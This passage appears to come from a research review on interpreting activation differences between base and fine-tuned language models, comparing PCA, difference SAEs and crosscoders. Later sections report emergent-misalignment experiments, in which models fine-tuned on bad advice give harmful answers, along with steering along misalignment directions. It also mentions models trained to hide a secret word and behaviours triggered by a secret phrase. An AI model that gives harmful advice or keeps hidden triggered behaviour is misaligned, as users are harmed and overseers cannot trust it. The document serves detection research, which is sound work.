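However, the first token could produce the same pattern, and Chopra doesn't mention excluding it. In texts of 100 tokens, a constant first-token difference 19 times as long as the typical difference elsewhere would produce a leading share of 79%. If that difference stayed the same through the layers while the others grew, its share would fall. For the sentence task, the cosines imply that the squared differences grew about tenfold relative to the activations, which would lower the leading share from 79% to about 27%, compared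 with the measured 33%.

The calculation also comes fairly close for arithmetic and tool calling, but it predicts more than twice the measured share for refusals. It assumes that ordinary activations have the same length at both layers, and the rounded cosines make it imprecise. It shows only that a large drop can occur even if fine-tuning works the same way at different depths.

Independent evidence gives some reason to suspect the first token. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 3 1B. Delisle and Tan also examined Gemma Scope 2, the set of published dictionaries for Gemma 3 that Chopra used. When they excluded the first component, the share of variance that the dictionaries left unexplained was about 2.1 times as large. By their formula, the first component held about half of the variance in the activations they tested. But nobody has shown that fine-tuning changed the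 first token's activations much at layer 7. Rerunning the analysis without the start marker would test this.

Chopra measured each model on test examples from its own training task, so these spectra show how the model changed on that task, not how many directions the whole change spans.

### The features closest to the main directions

Chopra also tried to interpret the main directions using a sparse autoencoder with 262,144 features. A language model sorted the descriptions of the closest features into seven categories, such as code, safety and reasoning. One category, "collateral", was for trivia and other features unrelated to what the training was meant to teach.

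At layer 22, collateral features made up at least half of the features close to the main directions in every task, including seven out of ten for arithmetic. Chopra writes that they were the largest group at both layers, but in the layer 7 counts they tied with features for text structure in two tasks and were outnumbered by reasoning features in the refusal task.

These features may seem irrelevant partly because of the dictionary. Each has a cosine above 0.5, or below −0.5, with a main direction. At most four perpendicular features could reach 0.5, so ten such features must overlap heavily. Delisle and Tan found that when one direction dominates the activations, autoencoders often represent it with dozens of partly aligned features, and a new training run produces a different set. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 of these features were active almost only at the start marker. If the same happened here,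 the features' descriptions would be little help in understanding the fine-tuning. The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected in their tests, so this explanation is uncertain for Gemma 3.

In a second test, Chopra shifted the base model's activations along each component by one standard deviation and counted the features that switched on or off. Code features were the largest group at layer 22 for both arithmetic and sentence inference, although neither task involves programming. For sentence inference, they made up 40% of the features, but that was only four out of ten.

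The test also has a problem if the leading component comes from the first token. In the 100-token example, one standard deviation is about twice the length of a typical difference. The test would push ordinary tokens that far in a direction fine-tuning had not moved them, and that alone could switch unrelated features. Minder's team had a related problem with Gemma 3 1B and left one of its fine-tunes out of a summary, because the base model's activations at the start marker already translated into many programming words.

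Chopra's claim that safety training mainly affects early layers depends on how the study counted features. It reports 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for refusals, the only task with more at layer 7 than at layer 22. The study selected components that switched unusually many features and counted the top ten from each. It selected three components at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the totals don't measure how much each layer changed. The cosines show a larger change at layer 22 for every task, including refusals.

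### The largest changes are in the last layers

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied broader instruction tuning in Mistral-7B and in published OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens, then compared the base and fine-tuned models at every layer. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 when the texts' activations are arranged the same way in both models, apart from rotation and overall scale.

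In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. The length of the mean shift was below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 in the last five. The largest singular value of the activations also rose sharply near the end, so larger activations may explain some of the increase in the mean shift. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so they are an unlikely cause in at least that model.

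The layers that change most may not be the ones that matter most for the new behaviour. Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained LoRA adapters in different parts of OLMo 2 7B on arithmetic. Training only one segment in the upper middle of the model gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top fifth of the layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

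The study measured the entropy effective rank of each model's own activations, not of the activation differences, so it can't confirm Chopra's pattern. This rank fell sharply in about the last fifth of the layers, both before and after fine-tuning. If the differences followed the same pattern, they would become more concentrated near the output, whereas Chopra found them less concentrated at layer 22 than at layer 7. The two studies used different models, prompts and averaging, so there is not yet a general rule for how the rank of the change varies with depth.

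## What a steep spectrum does and does not show

Suppose an analyst has run two models on identical tokens, analysed the first token separately, and found that three components still hold 80% of the variance of the activation differences on new prompts. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. A few components hold most of the variance.
2. So the change lies in a few dimensions.
3. So training taught the model only a few things.
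4. So those components cause the new behaviour.
5. So removing them would undo the training.

PCA can show only that a few components hold most of the variance. Any further claim needs other evidence, and researchers have gathered some, mostly on models trained for a narrow purpose.

### Most of the variance is not the whole change

Activation differences can be concentrated in very few directions. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* compared one model's activations on contrasting prompts and found that the first principal component of the six average differences held 68% to 97% of their variance. That component would have held 20% if the six differences had been perpendicular and equal in length. When components like this also fit new prompts, it is fair to call the change low-dimensional in the sense that a few numbers per token reconstruct most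 of the squared difference.

The rest of the variance can still contain information. The same study trained linear probes to tell the two versions of each prompt apart. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the probes were at least 99% accurate for all six properties. Probes for different properties used nearly perpendicular directions, so they can't all have used the one dominant direction. But random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so this is weak evidence that the model represents the six properties independently.

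*Fresh in memory* provides a clearer case. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn, each about different famous people under made-up names. It then asked the model about these names and averaged the activations for each dataset. Projected onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training. A probe could tell names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names it had not seen. Yet the plane that captured most of the variation among the six averages held only 1.13% of the variance of the activations.

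This result is about one model's activations, not differences, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information. After extra training, the model could report which of two datasets a name came from about 80% of the time, but the researchers don't claim that it draws on this knowledge in ordinary use.

The apparent size of a change also depends on how the activations are represented. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, layer 22 activations from before and after training on sentence inference had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the similarity was only 0.56 when the same activations were expressed as sparse-autoencoder features.

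### A few dimensions can hold many lessons

Even a change that lies exactly in two dimensions can consist of many separate effects. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation by one unit on each of twelve kinds of text, in directions that point to the twelve hours of a clock face. All the differences lie in one plane, so PCA gives two components with half of the variance each. Three or a hundred evenly spaced directions would give the same result.

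When two components have equal variance, neither means anything by itself, because any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane fits the data equally well. Components with nearly equal variances are also unreliable. With N independent rows of normally distributed data, the sampling error in a component's variance is about √(2/N) of that variance, or 10% for 200 rows. Two components that hold 10% and 9.5% of the total variance could therefore easily change places or mix in a second sample.

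PCA also makes its components perpendicular, whether or not the underlying effects are. Suppose that training makes a model more cautious on some texts and more formal on others. The two effects vary independently and equally strongly, and their directions have a cosine of 0.5. PCA then finds a first component with 75% of the variance, halfway between caution and formality, and a second with 25%, which is caution minus formality. An analyst might report one major effect and one minor one, although training had two equally strong effects. Adding the second component to a model would make it more cautious and *less* formal, which training did not do.

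The number of directions can also overstate how many things the model learned. Nonlinear layers combine a shift with the content of each text, so a single lesson can produce activation differences in hundreds of directions. A concentrated spectrum also doesn't guarantee that there was a lesson at all. In Altaf's experiments, shuffled text gave the most concentrated weight updates, and swapping half of the preference labels left the spectrum almost unchanged.

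### Reading the training topic from the average difference

The best evidence that a few directions can summarise what a model learned in fine-tuning comes from the Activation Difference Lens, the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It uses five vectors per model rather than principal components. Each vector is the average activation difference at one of the first five token positions of ordinary web text, recorded at the middle layer.

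Julian Minder's team translated each vector into words with a technique called Patchscope. They gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that pairs each of several words with a copy of itself, which sets up a pattern of repetition. At the last position, they replaced the model's activation with a scaled copy of the average difference and took the words the model then predicted as the translation. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the base model and the kind of training.

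They also steered the models by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations as the models generated text. They chose the multiple with an automated search for the largest value at which the text stayed coherent. On 20 ordinary chat requests, the steered answers resembled the training data much more than the unsteered answers did.

The team tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An AI agent received the translated words and the steered answers, could ask the models up to five questions, and then described the training. A second AI model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic.

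| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With the activation results, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| With the activation results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without them, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A handful of vectors were therefore enough to identify what most of these models had been trained on. But each model had been trained on only one topic, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on twenty topics would have twenty readable directions.

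The experiments with mixed data suggest that the trace reflects how uniform the training data was more than how much the model learned. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models still learned many of the false facts, although mixing reduced this too, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Minder's team suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, but this stops helping when ordinary texts are mixed in.

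Chat-tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no detectable trace, and more realistic training on a single field left a partial one. The team also subtracted the activations of models without chat training from those of models that had been chat-tuned and then taught false facts. This difference includes everything learned in chat-tuning, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A prominent direction can therefore come from a small final stage of training on a single theme.

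### One direction in several misaligned models

Emergent misalignment provides another argument that fine-tuning teaches a model few lessons. If models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice all change in the same direction, they may have learned one general thing instead of three. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes the main result, from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), who found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and could use a direction from one model to suppress misaligned behaviour in another.

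Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how closely the activation shifts of three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct agreed in direction. The index of agreement averaged 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of the same kind. This comparison does not rule out that training on good advice could produce part of the same shift.

It is less clear that the training taught the model this direction. Nadaf extracted a similar structure from the model before any misalignment training. The model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. An SVD of the activation differences gave four directions for each of four subject areas, and these overlapped across areas about 657 times more than random directions would. On this account, the model could already represent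 a reckless speaker, and fine-tuning made it do so by default. A steep spectrum would look the same whether training had created a direction or only increased the use of an existing one.

### Variance is not causal importance

To a first approximation, adding a small vector δ to an activation changes an output, such as the log-probability of a refusal, by g·δ, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the activation. The part of this effect that runs along a component v, a vector of length one, is

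(g·v)(v·δ)

PCA measures how much the difference δ varies along a direction v, but it does not measure g·v, the model's sensitivity to that direction. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01, while another has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2. The first has 400 times the variance of the second, but it typically changes the output by only 0.1, while the second changes it by 1.

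Some directions are easy to read from a model's activations but have little effect on its output. In the metacognition study, probes in the larger Qwen3 models classified almost perfectly whether a prompt asked for an explanation suited to an expert or to a child. But adding the probe's direction to the activations hardly changed the level at which the model wrote. The same procedure worked for some other properties, including how much effort the model put into an answer.

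To show that a component causes a behaviour, an analyst has to change it and observe what the model does. Let P be the projection onto the chosen components. The two basic edits, made at every token position while the model runs, are

add to the base model: h (base) + Pδ

remove from the fine-tuned model: h (fine-tuned) − Pδ

If P covered every direction, the first edit would turn the base activation into the fine-tuned one, and the second would do the reverse. Steering is a cruder version of the first edit because it adds one fixed vector everywhere. It needs only one model at a time, but the researcher chooses its strength and can set it higher than anything training produced.

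Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour needs it. If either of two directions is enough, adding one produces the behaviour, but removing one doesn't stop it, because the other still works. If the behaviour needs both directions, adding one does nothing, while removing one stops it. An analyst therefore needs both tests to find out whether a direction is sufficient, necessary or both.

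Both edits need to be compared with edits of the same size along random directions. This is easy when adding a vector, because a random vector can have the same length. It is harder for removal, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions a random direction holds on average about 0.02% of the variance of the differences. Removing it changes almost nothing, so a component with 60% of the variance would look important by comparison whatever it did.

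Minder's team handled this problem well. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's value, then did the same along 64 control directions. Each control was the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text, so it probably lay among directions that the model actually uses. Replacing the activation along the average difference worsened three models' predictions of their own training documents much more than the control replacements did. On ordinary web text, it slightly improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, which fits the explanation that they had overfitted. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect on web text was no larger than with the controls.

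### Adding works better than removing

Nadaf ran both kinds of test on misalignment, using the reckless-speaker directions. An AI judge counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent.

| Experiment | Reckless-speaker directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Added to a model with no misalignment training | Misaligned answers rise from 0% to 45.4% with the dose | No misaligned answers |
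| Removed throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% misaligned |
| Removed after fine-tuning, while the model writes | Misalignment falls by 36% | Rises by 1.6% |

This is good evidence that the directions can cause misalignment and that the fine-tuning relied on them, but much weaker evidence that removing them undoes the training. When Nadaf removed the directions from a finished model, about two-thirds of the misalignment remained, either because other directions also carried the behaviour or because the edit was too weak.

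When prevention was complete, the model trained without these directions also no longer gave the bad advice in its training data, so the edit may have blocked the learning of that advice and not only its spread to other topics. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the real one but not the same share of the activations' energy, so this comparison has the weakness described above. All the results come from a single author and one 14-billion-parameter model, and the directions come from contrasting prompts, not from PCA on the difference between a base and a fine-tuned model.

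Editing the weights worked even less well. Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along these directions, which was 0.3% of its size, and misalignment did not fall. In another test, Nadaf removed the directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then measured how strongly the reckless-speaker vector had to be added to bring the misalignment back. The required strength was the same as before the edit, and about 97% of the newly extracted direction lay in the space that the edit had removed. However, all the weight edits translated activation directions into weights in the same way, and Nadaf notes that the result overlapped the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict, so another method might do better.

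The effect of removing a direction also depends on the method. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that pushed activations away from a persona direction during fine-tuning instead of projecting the direction out. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, with one run per condition. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating after the constant push drives the coordinate below zero.

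Haseeb and Tahir intervened on attention heads instead of removing a direction. In three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they looked for the heads that moved activations most towards a misalignment direction, calculated from the contrast between harmful and harmless answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the base model's heads would have produced.

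| Training data | Misaligned answers, no edit | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones from the same layers, but some misalignment remained in every model, and more than half remained in the medical model. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

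In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry with other methods and models. Adding a misalignment direction to a base model reliably produced harmful answers, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced them less. They suggest that the direction mainly amplifies harmful answers, so subtracting it has less effect. Alternatively, the fine-tuned model may have several ways of producing the same behaviour.

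A successful removal would also have to restore whatever fine-tuning had damaged and leave unrelated abilities intact. A drop in one behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the fine-tuning has been undone. The evaluation should include tests on which the base and fine-tuned models already agreed.

### Sparse does not mean low-rank

PCA finds a few directions that describe the differences across all tokens. A change may instead be *sparse*, meaning that each token's difference uses only a few directions but different tokens use different ones. In the clock-face example, each text moves activations along exactly one of twelve directions, but the two principal components don't reveal those twelve. A difference SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activation differences, might recover them all.

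Dumas and colleagues trained difference SAEs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One had 2,304 features, as many as the residual stream has dimensions. It used about 100 of them at each token and explained 76% of the variance. This description was fairly sparse, but it gives no reason to think that the change was low-rank.

To measure what the features do, Dumas and colleagues added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. As a baseline, they ran the unmodified base activations through the same layers. They also repeated the test adding only the part of the difference that each method had failed to reconstruct.

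| Method | Share of the gap closed by the reconstruction | Share closed by what the method missed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder's reconstruction error was thus as useful as its reconstruction. The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance and closed 88% of the gap, so the variance it missed mattered less than its size would suggest. The smaller difference SAE, with 2,304 features, closed 82% of the gap. Nobody has yet reported the same test with the strongest principal components in place of the features. It would need no new training and would show directly how many components the change in behaviour requires.

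Difference SAEs can also find effects in particular contexts. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) describe a two-week project, which they call preliminary, in *SAE on activation differences*. They looked for tokens where the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B made very different predictions, then estimated which features accounted for the difference. They found single features for playing a role and for expressing uncertainty. Steering with the uncertainty feature made the model sound unsure even about questions with definite answers. Another feature mostly suppressed the phrase "or concerns". In a hybrid of the two models, adding this feature cut the share of greetings that continued with the phrase from 42% to 2%. Because they chose features by their effect on predictions, a feature with very little variance could still rank first.

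### What a crosscoder adds

A difference SAE can't distinguish a new feature from heavier use of an old one. If a feature's strength rises from 5 to 7, the activation difference is the same as when it rises from 0 to 2. A *crosscoder* keeps the two models' activations separate. It learns one dictionary for both models, with one direction per feature for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model. If the base direction's length is near zero, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

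In Dumas and colleagues' first crosscoder, most of the thousands of features that appeared specific to the chat model were present in both models. The cause was a training penalty on total activation strength, which could shrink a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model had the feature, or split one shared feature into a base version and a chat version. Replacing this penalty with a limit on the number of active features removed the false chat-specific features. The remaining ones were easier to interpret and included features for refusing requests and for recognising false statements by the user.

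Crosscoders still favour shared features, because one shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for two models at once. They are therefore likely to miss small, rare changes, which are common in narrow fine-tunes. Kassem and colleagues' version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds an objective that trains these features to predict the activation difference. For each of ten narrow fine-tunes, it found at least one feature that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering. The best earlier crosscoder did so for six. The effects were weak for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

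Kassem and colleagues also tested whether their method produces false differences by running it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each feature, they divided its length in one copy by the sum of its lengths in both, so 0.5 means the lengths are equal. The values ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, and no feature stood out.

| Method | What it can find that the others may miss | Main weakness |
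|---|---|---|
| PCA | A shift shared by nearly all tokens, and the number of dimensions a change needs | Components may be mixtures of effects, and rare changes rank low |
| Difference SAE | Overlapping features that are each active on few tokens | Can't separate a new feature from heavier use of an old one |
| Crosscoder | Whether a feature exists in one model or in both | Favours shared features, and some versions report false differences |

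Unlike sparse autoencoders, PCA gives nearly the same result every time it is run on the same data. An analyst can combine the two methods by subtracting the mean shift and any dominant component, studying those separately, and training the autoencoder on the remainder.

All three methods can miss a behaviour that the sampled texts don't trigger. Kassem and colleagues reduce this risk by having the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then running both models on all the answers. The sample then includes any behaviour that appears in the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers, even if the analyst did not know to look for it. A behaviour that depends on a secret phrase would still be absent unless a prompt contained that phrase.
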